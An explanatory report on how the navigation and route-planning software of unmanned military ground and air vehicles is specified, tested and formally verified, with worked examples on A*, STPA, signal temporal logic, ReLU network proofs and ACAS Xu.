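# Assuring the navigation and route-planning software of unmanned ground and air vehicles before combat use

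## How unmanned vehicles plan and follow a route, and what assurance means

An unmanned vehicle is a ground vehicle or an aircraft with no driver or pilot aboard. For a long time, people steered these vehicles by radio while watching through a camera. Many newer ones steer themselves for part or all of a trip. A person enters a destination, and software on board plans a route and moves the vehicle along it. Autonomy software means all the software that lets a vehicle sense, plan and move without continuous human control.

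The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence. Autonomy means that people have handed a task to a machine, and AI is one means of doing that task, so a vehicle that runs entirely on hand-written rules can still be autonomous. The guidebook also explains why such software should be checked before anyone relies on it: when no person is at the controls, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the people who design, build and test the system. A soldier driving a truck can notice soft ground ahead, but if software drives, someone must have designed it to handle soft ground and tested that it does.

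The running example is an invented tracked supply vehicle that must carry water and ammunition across 10 km of fields and woods. It drives at 3 metres per second, a jogging pace, so the trip takes about 56 minutes if nothing goes wrong. It has cameras, a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses), an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation, a satellite navigation receiver and a radio. Its operator enters a grid square as the destination and tells it to go.

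### From a grid square to a turn of the tracks

The software first needs the vehicle's position, and estimating it is called localisation. The conventional method combines satellite fixes with inertial measurements. Where fixes are poor, the software can align each lidar scan with earlier ones to compute how far the vehicle has moved. Small errors add up because each new position is calculated from the last. Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, use a lidar-inertial method of this kind on a Clearpath Warthog, a wheeled research robot. Alternatively, a neural network can estimate the vehicle's movement from successive camera frames, after training on frames for which engineers had recorded the true movement.

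The next step, perception and mapping, turns sensor readings into a map of the surroundings. According to *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026), most practical off-road robots build a local map, estimate from it where the vehicle can drive (the ground's traversability), and plan over the result. The paper's own map is a top-down grid of 62,500 cells, each 40 cm wide, covering 100 m by 100 m. Each cell gets a cost, a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. Conventionally, engineers write the rules that set the cost, for instance that steeper or rougher ground gets a higher cost. Such rules are known to mistake tall grass that the vehicle could push through for a wall of the same height.

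The learned approach takes its costs from human driving. Triest and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the costs that would explain observed behaviour. The training program plans a path over its current cost map and compares it with the path a human driver took across the same 50 m of ground. It then raises the cost of cells that only the planned path used, lowers the cost of cells that only the driver used, and repeats. The same network learns to fill in ground that the sensors cannot reach, using measurements the robot took later, as it drove past, as the correct answers. Nobody has to label images by hand. In trials on a real vehicle, filling in the map and allowing for uncertain costs together reduced navigation errors by up to 80%, at slightly higher speed.

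The route planner chooses the overall path to the goal, over kilometres and minutes. Its classic method is graph search: treat each cell of a large map as a point, link neighbouring cells, and look for the cheapest chain of links from start to goal. The A* algorithm does this efficiently by always extending the most promising partial route. It ranks each partial route ending at a cell *n* by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

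where g(n) is the cost so far and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. As long as h never exceeds the true remaining cost, the route that A* returns is the cheapest on that map. This guarantee is mathematical and holds for every map of this kind.

Machine learning can help build the map that a planner searches. Viswanath and colleagues trained a network to estimate traversability from satellite pictures, aerial lidar and public map data, using 1,130 km of recorded human driving. The training treats driven ground as passable and undriven ground as unknown, because ground that nobody drove on may still be passable. A conventional search based on A* then finds a route using the network's estimates. The network is a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules people wrote. Software that combines learned components with conventional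 planning or control is a hybrid system.

In a field trial on four routes totalling about 1.7 km, the Warthog drove 5.5% farther than a human operator had when it used its route planner, and 13.9% farther without it. The operator had to intervene twice with the planner and 14 times without it. On one of these routes, an embankment hid the flat ground beyond it from the robot's sensors. The robot went round when it used the route planner, but when it worked from its local map alone, it climbed the embankment and came dangerously close to a lake.

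The motion planner chooses the next few seconds of movement around obstacles. A common method is model predictive control, in which the software uses a model of the vehicle to predict where different sequences of steering and speed commands would lead. It picks a good sequence, carries out only the start of it, and then plans again from the new position. The Warthog's version tries many randomly varied sequences and blends them, giving the most weight to the best-scoring ones. Sampling-based planning instead picks random positions and headings and links those that the vehicle can reach without a collision, growing a tree of possible movements until a branch reaches the goal. This helps where a full grid would be too large, for example when position, heading, speed and altitude all matter.

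Reinforcement learning can replace the motion planner with a trained policy, a network that turns sensor readings directly into a movement. The policy is trained on very many practice drives, usually simulated. It gains reward for progress and loses it for collisions, and training adjusts the network's settings to favour whatever earned more reward. After a bad turn, an engineer can check a model predictive controller's log to see which other movements it compared and how it scored each one, but a trained policy usually leaves no such record.

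The controller, the last step in the chain, turns the planned movement into steering, throttle or control-surface commands. A conventional path-following controller measures the vehicle's sideways distance from its path and its angle to the path, then steers to reduce both. Tisland, Baksaas and Mathiassen (2022) point out in *How extending the kinematic model affects path following in off-road terrain* that such controllers often rely on ideal vehicle models whose assumptions about terrain no longer hold off road. Tracks slip on wet clay, for example, so the same command produces a wider turn there than on gravel. A learned controller might use a neural network trained on driving records to predict the slip and correct the command.

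The motion planner can also send information back to the route planner. On another route the Warthog met a heap of sand that was missing from the large map. The motion planner detected the blockage and halted the robot, the software added a high-cost patch to the map there, and the route planner searched again and found a way round. Viswanath and colleagues also report that the handover between the two planners remains sensitive to its timing and to how far ahead the motion planner looks, so two planners that each work well can still fail together. Some designers divide the software differently. *Development of off-road autonomy for unmanned ground vehicles* (Thoresen, Baksaas and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian vehicle whose software is divided into perception, motion planning and trajectory tracking.

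### How a wrong map spoils a correct search

Suppose the supply vehicle has to cross a meadow. The map divides the area into cells 100 m wide. The vehicle can move up, down or sideways. A route's total is the sum of the values of the cells it enters, including the goal.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (rough pasture) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **B** (short grass) | start | 1 | 1 | 1 | goal, 1 |
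| **C** (woods) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

On the planner's map, A* finds the lowest-cost route, which runs straight along row B and costs 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. But cell B3 is a grass-covered bog that looks like the cells on either side in a satellite picture. Its true cost is 50, so the straight route costs 53, and the vehicle sinks. With the right cost for B3, the same search would have chosen the route up through A2, A3 and A4 and back down, for a cost of 9.

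The map can also set a cost too high. If B3 holds tall, soft grass and the map gives it a cost of 50, the search chooses a detour with a cost of 9 when the true cost of crossing is only 4. The vehicle arrives late and spends longer in the open. Viswanath and colleagues saw a mild form of this in the field, where their learned costs were too high at the edges between grass and brush and sent the robot around lightly wooded ground that a human would have driven through.

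The search worked correctly in both cases. One remedy is to have the network give a range of possible costs for each cell, though the planner still needs a single number. Triest and colleagues name two usual choices: the average, or the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over only the worst outcomes. Suppose the network gives B3 a 95% chance of being grass (cost 1) and a 5% chance of being bog (cost 50). The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45, so the straight route costs 6.45 and the vehicle still drives into the bog. Averaging over the worst tenth of outcomes, half of which are bog, gives 25.5. The straight route then costs 28.5, so the search chooses the route around B3.

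With that caution, the detour is unnecessary 19 times out of 20. The decision to detour also depends on the network's percentages. If the network had put the chance of bog at one in a thousand, the average over the worst tenth would be about 1.5, and the planned route would again lead straight through.

### What changes in the air

For a ground vehicle, most of the difficulty comes from the surface and the obstacles on it, such as mud, ditches, fallen trees and wire. Many of these are hidden until the vehicle is close. An aircraft at altitude meets far fewer obstacles, mainly high ground and other aircraft, but when it flies low it must also avoid masts and cables. Wind can also push it off course.

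The ground vehicle's great advantage is that it can stop. At 3 metres per second, with half a second's delay and moderate braking of 2 metres per second squared, the supply vehicle halts within about 4 m. Stopping may make it an easy target, but it gives the software time to plan again or wait for a person. A fixed-wing aircraft must keep above a minimum speed to stay in the air, so the nearest it can come to waiting is to fly in circles. At 100 metres per second and banked at 45 degrees, it turns with a radius of about 1 km. Circling requires fuel, clear airspace and a fair idea of its own position, so a fault that would only strand the supply vehicle can destroy a fixed-wing aircraft. Helicopters and small multi-rotor drones fall in between because they can hover.

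### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

The US Air Force splits the software of its new Collaborative Combat Aircraft into flight autonomy and mission autonomy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). These aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside a crewed fighter and take direction from its pilot. Flight autonomy covers the basics of flying and includes the autopilot, which miscalculated weight and balance and caused a YFQ-42A to crash in April 2026. Mission autonomy takes broad instructions from a human, works out the manoeuvres needed to carry them out, and commands the flight software. In the supply vehicle, the controller would be part of flight autonomy and the route planner part of mission autonomy, with the boundary somewhere near the motion planner.

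In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A, the programme's other design, high-level directives in flight instead of steering it, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The aircraft's software turned these directives into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Such instructions can include much more than a destination. When the US Navy tested a tool that translates human mission plans for an autonomous aircraft, the plans set out roles, timing, authorities and limitations (Ryan, 2026, *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft*).

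General Atomics and Anduril build the aircraft, while Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are among the firms writing the mission software. A common set of interfaces is meant to let the aircraft and software from different companies work together. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents flight tests on both aircraft as a demonstration that mission software need not be tied to one airframe. The aircraft makers are responsible for integrating the software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

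Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026) reports that both makers won production contracts in June 2026, while three other firms were still competing over the autonomy. In late September, an Air Force general was still describing the choice of mission software as close, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*. Being able to swap software helps the buyer but makes more work for whoever has to judge safety, because evidence about an aircraft with one supplier's software does not automatically carry over to the same aircraft with another's. A shared interface standardizes the format of a command to turn, but somebody still has to check, for each pairing of aircraft and software, whether the aircraft can fly that turn at its present weight and speed.

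### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification checks that software meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that the requirements match the real task and the real world. Under the Department of Defense's similar definitions, verification measures a system against its specification, and validation measures it against the operational need in the most realistic environment achievable. Engineers also validate simulators by checking that they behave enough like the real world for their intended use.

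The meadow example shows how verification and validation differ. Suppose the requirement is that, on any cost map, the route planner shall return the lowest-cost route from start to goal. Engineers could verify this by proving that the program implements A* correctly, or by running it on thousands of small maps and comparing each answer with an exhaustive search. The planner would pass, and the route of cost 4 that it returns on the meadow map is correct for that map. Validation would mean taking the map out to the meadow, or driving a test vehicle across it, and finding the bog. Verification could not have found the bog, because the requirement covers only the numbers in the map, not whether they match the ground.

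Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. An officer deciding whether to send the supply vehicle needs that confidence, and a verified planner and one surveyed meadow are not enough to provide it. The officer has to know the operating envelope, the stated conditions of terrain, weather, speed and threat in which the vehicle has to work, because a map checked in a dry August is weak evidence of ground conditions in November. The officer also needs to know what the vehicle does when its tracks begin to sink.

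The officer also needs to know how often the map is wrong. A 10 km route crosses 100 cells of 100 m. If the map shows a bog as grass in one cell in a thousand, and these errors are independent, the chance of meeting at least one such bog on a trip is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Real errors are rarely independent. Bogs cluster along streams, so most routes might meet none, while a vehicle sent repeatedly down the same bad route would sink every time.

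## Stating what safe behaviour is

Verification needs a requirement that some observable event would violate. In the meadow example, the route planner would have violated its requirement by returning a suboptimal route on even one map. But if the requirement is "the vehicle shall move safely across country" and the vehicle brushes a hedge at walking pace, one tester may record a failure and another may not, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

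Requirements for navigation seldom meet that standard. In its guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the Department of Defense considers requirements for hardware, power and communications manageable, but finds those for autonomous behaviour often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable. Its example is a robot arm that must avoid objects while picking up a tool. Engineers without a background in autonomy may write requirements so detailed that they leave the designer nothing to decide and contradict each other, such as "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool". If they fix this by listing the objects to avoid, the arm will eventually encounter one that is not on the list. They may instead delete every behavioural requirement as untestable and keep only a broad goal, which gives the designer too little guidance.

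Requirements for the supply vehicle can go wrong in the same ways. "The vehicle shall not touch vegetation" keeps it out of the meadow altogether, while "the vehicle shall avoid trees, walls, vehicles and people" omits a strand of fence wire. The right action depends on the situation, so a complete requirement has to state both, and nobody can foresee every situation. Human drivers fill the gaps themselves. A sergeant who sends a driver to second platoon with water does not need to mention the soldiers asleep beside the track, but somebody has to write that down for software.

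The guidebook advises requirement writers to specify what the system must achieve but not how, to set measurable goals, to check for conflicts and to record the operating conditions they assume. For example, a human driver might recognise a bog by its reeds, but a vehicle might do better by measuring how far its tracks sink, so a requirement to look for reeds would hinder it. This advice helps only after someone has identified the hazard, which is the purpose of hazard analysis.

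### From a loss to a faulty command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a control problem. It starts from the harm people want to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps.

Analysts first list the losses, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle or a failed mission. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. They restate each hazard as a constraint, which is a condition the system must meet to avoid the hazard. For the supply vehicle, one loss is death or injury. A matching hazard is that the vehicle is moving and a person ahead is closer than its stopping distance. The constraint is that the vehicle must always be able to stop before reaching a person, which takes about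 4 m at 3 m/s. Leveson and Thomas warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means. One of their own examples is a vehicle that does not keep a "safe distance" from obstacles, and analysts would still have to specify that distance as a number.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. In STPA, anything that issues commands is a controller, including the operator and the motion planner. Each controller has a way of deciding and a process model, which is its current picture of the vehicle and the vehicle's surroundings. In the supply vehicle, commands pass from the operator through the route planner and motion planner to the software that drives the tracks, and sensor readings travel the other way.

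In the third step, analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could create a hazard. For the motion planner's command to stop, these might be:

| Fault in the stop command | Example |
|---|---|
| The planner does not give it | A person lies in the grass ahead and the vehicle drives on |
| The planner gives it in the wrong situation | The vehicle halts on a railway crossing |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | It comes when the person is 2 m away, half the distance needed |
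| The command lasts too short or too long a time | The vehicle moves off while the person is still getting up |

The fourth step is to find the causes. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer switched off its thruster in the air. The computer's process model showed the craft on the ground because vibration from the unfolding legs had produced a touchdown signal. A presentation published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, describes a loss of this kind, in which the engines stopped 40 m above the surface. The craft could crash without any part breaking because the software requirements did not include the false signals and programmers had started the software early to even out the load on the processor.

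The person in the grass can be harmed in much the same way. Suppose the vehicle's network learned to rate terrain from recorded human driving, and the drivers went through tall grass where nobody was lying. The network rates grass as easy to cross, the few laser returns from the person resemble returns from stems, and the process model shows clear ground. The sensors must therefore be able to detect a person lying in grass of a given height at a given distance. Delay could also cause the harm. If a camera detects the person but the map updates only once a second, the vehicle covers 3 m between updates, so the delay needs a limit. The planner might also order the stop in time but the tracks slide on wet clay, so engineers must calculate the stopping distance for the slipperiest ground on which the vehicle has to work.

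The US Air Force tried the method on a large unmanned jet, the XQ-58A. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an analysis made before the aircraft first flew under the control of neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in July 2023. Control would pass between a human, a conventional autopilot and the learned software during a flight, according to MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The Department of Defense reports that the STPA team still found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some handovers between human and software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make one handover safe could itself be dangerous.

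Thomas also co-wrote the handbook. The published summary of the case does not compare STPA with a second review by another method, so any careful fresh review might have found some of the 50 issues. Finding 50 issues also does not show how many remain. The Department of Defense cautions that the quality of results varies widely with the analysts' skill, and that STPA does not itself produce probabilities. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for the fourth step, partly so that reviewers can spot missing scenarios.

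### Writing a rule as a formula

STPA produces constraints in ordinary language. To check them against thousands of recorded drives, engineers need a form that a computer can evaluate, and signal temporal logic is one such form. It expresses rules about measured quantities that change over time. The letter G means "always" and F means "at some point", with time limits in square brackets. If d(t) is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle at time t, "always keep 2 m from obstacles" becomes

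G (d(t) ≥ 2)

A recorded drive either keeps this rule or breaks it, and the robustness value measures by how much:

robustness = min over t of (d(t) − 2)

If the rule sets a minimum distance of 2 m, distances of 5, 3.1 and 2.4 m give margins of 3, 1.1 and 0.4 m. The smallest margin is the 0.4 m by which the vehicle kept the rule. A negative margin would mean that it broke the rule.

A looser rule might let the vehicle come close for a moment, provided it is 2 m away again within five seconds:

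G (d(t) < 2 → F[0,5] (d(t) ≥ 2))

The arrow means "if, then". For "at some point", the computer takes the largest margin in the time allowed instead of the smallest. Suppose readings one second apart are 3, 1.5, 1.2 and 2.6 m. The strict rule scores −0.8. Under the looser rule, the best margins from each moment onwards are 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the lowest of these is 0.6, so the drive passes. The looser rule may be right if the obstacle is a gatepost, but the strict rule is right for a person.

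A good score can still be misleading. At 3 metres per second and one reading per second, the vehicle might record 2.4 m just before passing a thin tree and 2.4 m just after. If it drove straight, it passed the tree at 1.87 m, yet the score is 0.4. If d(t) comes from the vehicle's own lidar, a wire that the lidar misses never lowers the score, so testers need an independent measurement. A vehicle that never leaves the depot also satisfies the distance rule, so testers need a second rule that requires it to move, such as arrival within 75 minutes.

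*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) applies such formulas to learned policies as black boxes, where the evaluator sees how the robot moves but cannot access the software inside. A regulator writes the rules, records runs and scores them, and a designer uses the scores to change the rewards and retrain the policy. *ROVER* tests this on the racing game Mario Kart and on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, with 100 runs each before and after retraining.

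| Rule | Runs that kept it, before → after | Worst robustness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below 90 km/h | 30% → 83% | −12 → −10 |
| Game: return to the track within 60 time steps | 8% → 99% | −19 → −19 |
| Game: do not accelerate until a sharp turn levels out | 87% → 95% | −2.14 → −2.14 |
| Robot: end sharp turns within 50 steps | 9% → 36% | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% → 54% | −1.66 → −0.88 |
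| Robot: if within 0.5 m of an obstacle, move away within 50 steps | 45% → 67% | −0.23 → −0.22 |

Compliance rose by 39.5 percentage points on average. The abstract gives 43.8, which fits only if the sharp-turn rule improved by 53 points instead of the 27 in the results. After retraining, one run in 100 still broke the rule about leaving the track, as badly as before. Averages can also hide violations. Before retraining, 70% of runs broke the speed limit, by about 11 km/h on average. Average robustness on that rule was still −0.13, almost a pass, because the other runs had enough margin to offset the violations.

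It is unclear how much of the robot's improvement came from the rules. The first robot policy was deliberately under-trained. The second had a few hundred extra practice episodes as well as new rewards, and there was no comparison policy with only the extra practice. In the real-robot trial, the retrained policy drove a smoother path, though with more turns than in simulation. Sakano and colleagues claim a 27% improvement in that trial in their abstract, but their account of it contains no measurement to support the claim. The formulas measured the robot's faults only in recorded runs, and Sakano and colleagues state that their method does not search for rare failures. They also state that people may translate a rule into a formula in different ways.

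### The operating envelope

Every requirement depends on the operating envelope, the vehicle's stated conditions of use. A stopping distance calculated for gravel, for example, is too short for ice. The supply vehicle's envelope might include slopes up to 15 degrees, grass up to half a metre high and gaps in satellite navigation of up to ten minutes. The Department of Defense warns that without a clearly defined envelope, developers and users come to expect different things of the same system. Its guidebook uses the term "operational envelope" but does not define it in the glossary.

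Makers of self-driving cars use a similar idea, the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which they designed the car. A robotaxi operator can decline to drive outside it, for example by keeping cars that cannot handle snow in the depot when it snows. But an army may have to send supplies in the snow because soldiers are running out of water, and an opponent who knows that the vehicle performs badly in smoke has a reason to create it.

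The Department of Defense guidebook describes such a case, in which commanders want an autonomous system for a coming operation. Testers have not covered some of the expected conditions, and the system has already behaved in unintended ways several times, but using it immediately could save lives. The guidebook leaves open whether anyone can ethically use it. The supply vehicle's envelope is therefore incomplete if it only sets a grass-height limit of half a metre. Engineers must also specify how the vehicle recognises taller grass and what it then does.

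### Hard cases

Tall grass may hide a ditch or a person. Suppose trials show that the sensors detect a person lying in metre-high grass only from 2 m away. With the half-second delay and the braking assumed earlier, the stopping distance at speed v is 0.5v + v²/4, which reaches 2 m at 2 metres per second. To stop a metre short of the person, the vehicle has to slow to about 1.2 metres per second. Three kilometres of such grass would then take 42 minutes, instead of 17 at about 3 metres per second. A hidden ditch threatens mainly the vehicle, so a commander might accept the higher speed where soldiers have just searched the ground for people. The requirement can allow for this if it treats the two dangers separately.

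Stopping is harder to specify. A self-driving car in difficulty can usually pull over, and its designers can treat that as safe. If the supply vehicle loses track of its position on a bare ridge and stops, it obeys every rule about distance and speed but is in full view of the enemy. It may be destroyed, and may draw fire onto soldiers nearby. A rule to stop only under cover requires a map of what the enemy can see, and that map may be wrong. The rule also makes the vehicle keep driving while it is unsure of its position. Backing slowly along its own tracks to the last cover is perhaps the best choice, since it has just crossed that ground, but someone may have walked onto it since. For a fixed-wing aircraft, the requirement has to name a place to circle or come down.

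When the radio link fails, the designer has three obvious options, all hazardous. If the vehicle stops, it may block the only track or fall into enemy hands with its ammunition. If it turns back, it may meet friendly troops who do not expect it, or lead an observer to the depot. If it continues, it may drive into a village that the operator would have told it to avoid. Engineers can still write a testable requirement: after 30 seconds without a link, the vehicle shall carry out the action that the operator chose for that stretch of the route. Whether the operator chose well is a separate question that depends on how links fail in the field.

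A mission may also change after the tests. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which aircrews learned to use against moving vehicles. With autonomous systems, testers must do much of the work of proving such a new use, because no operator is continuously at the controls to adapt. The department's navigation examples are a surveillance aircraft that relies on GPS and must now fly where GPS is unavailable, and a ground vehicle designed for marked American roads that an army sends to Britain, where traffic keeps to the left. Commanders can mistakenly use a system where it will fail or leave it behind where it would have worked.

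Suppose the supply vehicle has to carry wounded soldiers back after delivering ammunition. The distance rule still holds, but hard braking and rough ground can now hurt a passenger, and the engineers set no limit on either when the vehicle carried only supplies. If they used STPA, they can add injury to a passenger as a new loss, trace which hazards and commands it affects, and repeat the relevant tests. Without such links between losses and requirements, they must either repeat every test or guess which ones to repeat.

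### Whether safety can be separated from the mission

In combat, it can seem pointless to specify safety separately from mission success. Suppose a safety rule makes a vehicle carrying ammunition slow to a crawl in fog so that it does not hit anyone. The ammunition arrives two hours late, and soldiers die because they have run out. The rule has reduced the risk of a fatal collision but increased the risk of deaths in combat. On this view, the only sensible requirement is to keep total harm low, and only the commander, on the day, can judge how to do that.

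But some kinds of harm can have their own requirements. Leveson and Thomas list loss of life and loss of mission as separate losses, which the people concerned can rank. A single hazard, such as driving too close to an obstacle, may lead to both, but each loss can still be stated separately. Whether the vehicle can stop short of a person in its path depends on its speed, braking and sensor range. Testers can measure all of these without knowing what the cargo is for, and the result means the same on a training range as under fire. Requirements can therefore set firm limits on direct harm to bystanders and the army's own troops. Risk to the vehicle itself is different, because a commander may reasonably sacrifice a vehicle to get ammunition through.

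This does not help the soldiers waiting in the fog. When delay also kills, a fixed speed limit takes away a choice the commander may want to make. The engineers could let the commander raise the limit for one trip and have the vehicle record who did so. They would also have to decide who may overrule the command to stop for a person, and on what evidence, because an opponent who learns of the rule could delay the ammunition by laying a dummy across the track.

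## Proving properties of planners and learned controllers

Once engineers have written a requirement as exactly as the 2-metre distance rule, they can try to prove that the software meets it. A test drive covers one case, while a formal proof covers every case that a mathematical description allows, including those no tester would think of. The proof does not apply to anything outside that description.

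### Guarantees about a planner

Proofs about a route planner are relative to its map. A planner is complete if it finds a route whenever the map contains one and reports failure when there is none. It is optimal if no route on the map has a lower total weight than the one it returns. A* is complete on any finite map with positive edge weights, and it is also optimal if its heuristic never overestimates the weight of the remaining route.

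A* repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest f and stops when the route it picks ends at the goal. If the map contained a cheaper route, some first part of that route would still be waiting to be extended. Because h never exceeds the true remaining cost, the f value of that part would be at most the cheaper route's total cost, which is less than the cost of the route A* picked. A* would therefore have picked that part first, so no cheaper route can exist on the map. The proof depends only on the costs in the map, so it also holds for the meadow map that shows a bog as grass.

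Sampling-based planners offer a weaker guarantee. Many are probabilistically complete, meaning that if a path exists, the chance of finding one approaches 1 as the number of random samples grows. Suppose the only way through a hedge is a gate, and one sample in a thousand lands in the gateway. The probability that the planner has missed the gate is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 1,000 samples, and about 0.7% after 5,000. A moving vehicle has to stop sampling at some point, and if it has found no path by then, it cannot determine whether the hedge is blocked or the planner missed the gate. The requirement therefore needs to set a time limit and specify what the vehicle does when the time runs out.

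Engineers often use model checking to verify decision logic, such as what a vehicle does when its radio fails. A program explores every state that a simplified model of the system can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. This is difficult because there are so many states. A model with just 20 on-off variables has over a million. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024 and found that 130 used model checking. Only 31 of the 181 applied formal methods to a system with a learned component, and no more than six of those were published in any one year.

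### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. A common kind is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Here is a network with two of them:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Let x₁ and x₂ be the speeds of the supply vehicle's left and right tracks, scaled between 0 and 1. Then y measures how sharply the vehicle turns. The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

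The quickest method is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it allows x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ to both equal 1, which is impossible.

Splitting the problem into cases removes the slack. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first ReLU is zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds.

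Each ReLU can be on or off, so proving a property of a network with n ReLUs can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ when n is 300. In practice, many combinations cannot occur, and a good program rules out large groups of combinations at once.

The engineers could instead have split the inputs. Halving each track's speed range gives four boxes, and the range method alone then proves y ≤ 1 in every box. This works well with two inputs, but a tiny camera image of 128 pixels has 128 inputs, and halving each range would give about 3 × 10³⁸ boxes.

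### Proofs about single decisions in ACAS Xu

Much of the research on verifying networks has used ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turning advice to avoid other aircraft. Its original design looks up the advice in a table of over 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. As an early prototype of a replacement, engineers trained 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each has 300 ReLUs and takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The software picks a network based on the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height.

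*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that searches for an input that would break a stated property of a neural network, and proves the property if it shows that no such input exists. The program writes the network as a set of equations and temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

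| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| Four checks of consistent advice, such as a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 for each | Proved |
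| Large height difference: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large height difference after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | False |

The 41 proofs about a distant intruder took about 110 hours of computing, and one of the single-network checks took 50 hours. Guy Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice, which may have been a turn. For those failures, the property needed correcting more than the networks did. The failure in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the table it was meant to replace, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

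These results concern the network's advice at a single moment. A proof that the network always advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead does not show that the turn prevents a collision, because that depends on how the aircraft moves and on what the network advises a second later.

### Following decisions through the vehicle's motion

Reachability analysis covers the whole loop of sensing, deciding and moving. It computes every state the vehicle could reach from a given set of starting states.

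Suppose the supply vehicle is driving along a track with a ditch 3 m from the centre line on each side. Once a second, its controller removes half of the sideways offset it measures, and the measurement may be wrong by up to 0.4 m. If p is the true offset and e the error, the next offset is

p − 0.5(p + e) = 0.5p − 0.5e

The analysis here starts with the set of all offsets up to 2 m on either side. The largest possible offset one second later is half of 2 m plus half of the maximum measurement error of 0.4 m, or 1.2 m. Repeating the calculation gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 m, approaching 0.4 m. None of these sets reaches the ditch. Every offset within 2 m leads to one that is also within 2 m, so the conclusion holds for a drive of any length. If the measurement could be wrong by 4 m, the set would grow to 3 m after one second and reach the ditch.

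The sets for a real vehicle have awkward shapes, so programs enclose them in simpler, slightly larger ones. If the enlarged sets stay clear of the ditch, so does the vehicle. If they touch it, the analysis is inconclusive, because the vehicle itself might never reach the ditch.

Reachability analysis can also work backwards from a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, applied this method to the 45 networks together with the aircraft's motion. They defined a collision as two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet (about 150 m) apart. Their program divides all such situations into small groups and calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It keeps only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision, then repeats the process second by second. If a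 chain of these positions reaches back to aircraft that started outside the system's range, about 18.5 km apart, the program has found a collision that the system fails to prevent.

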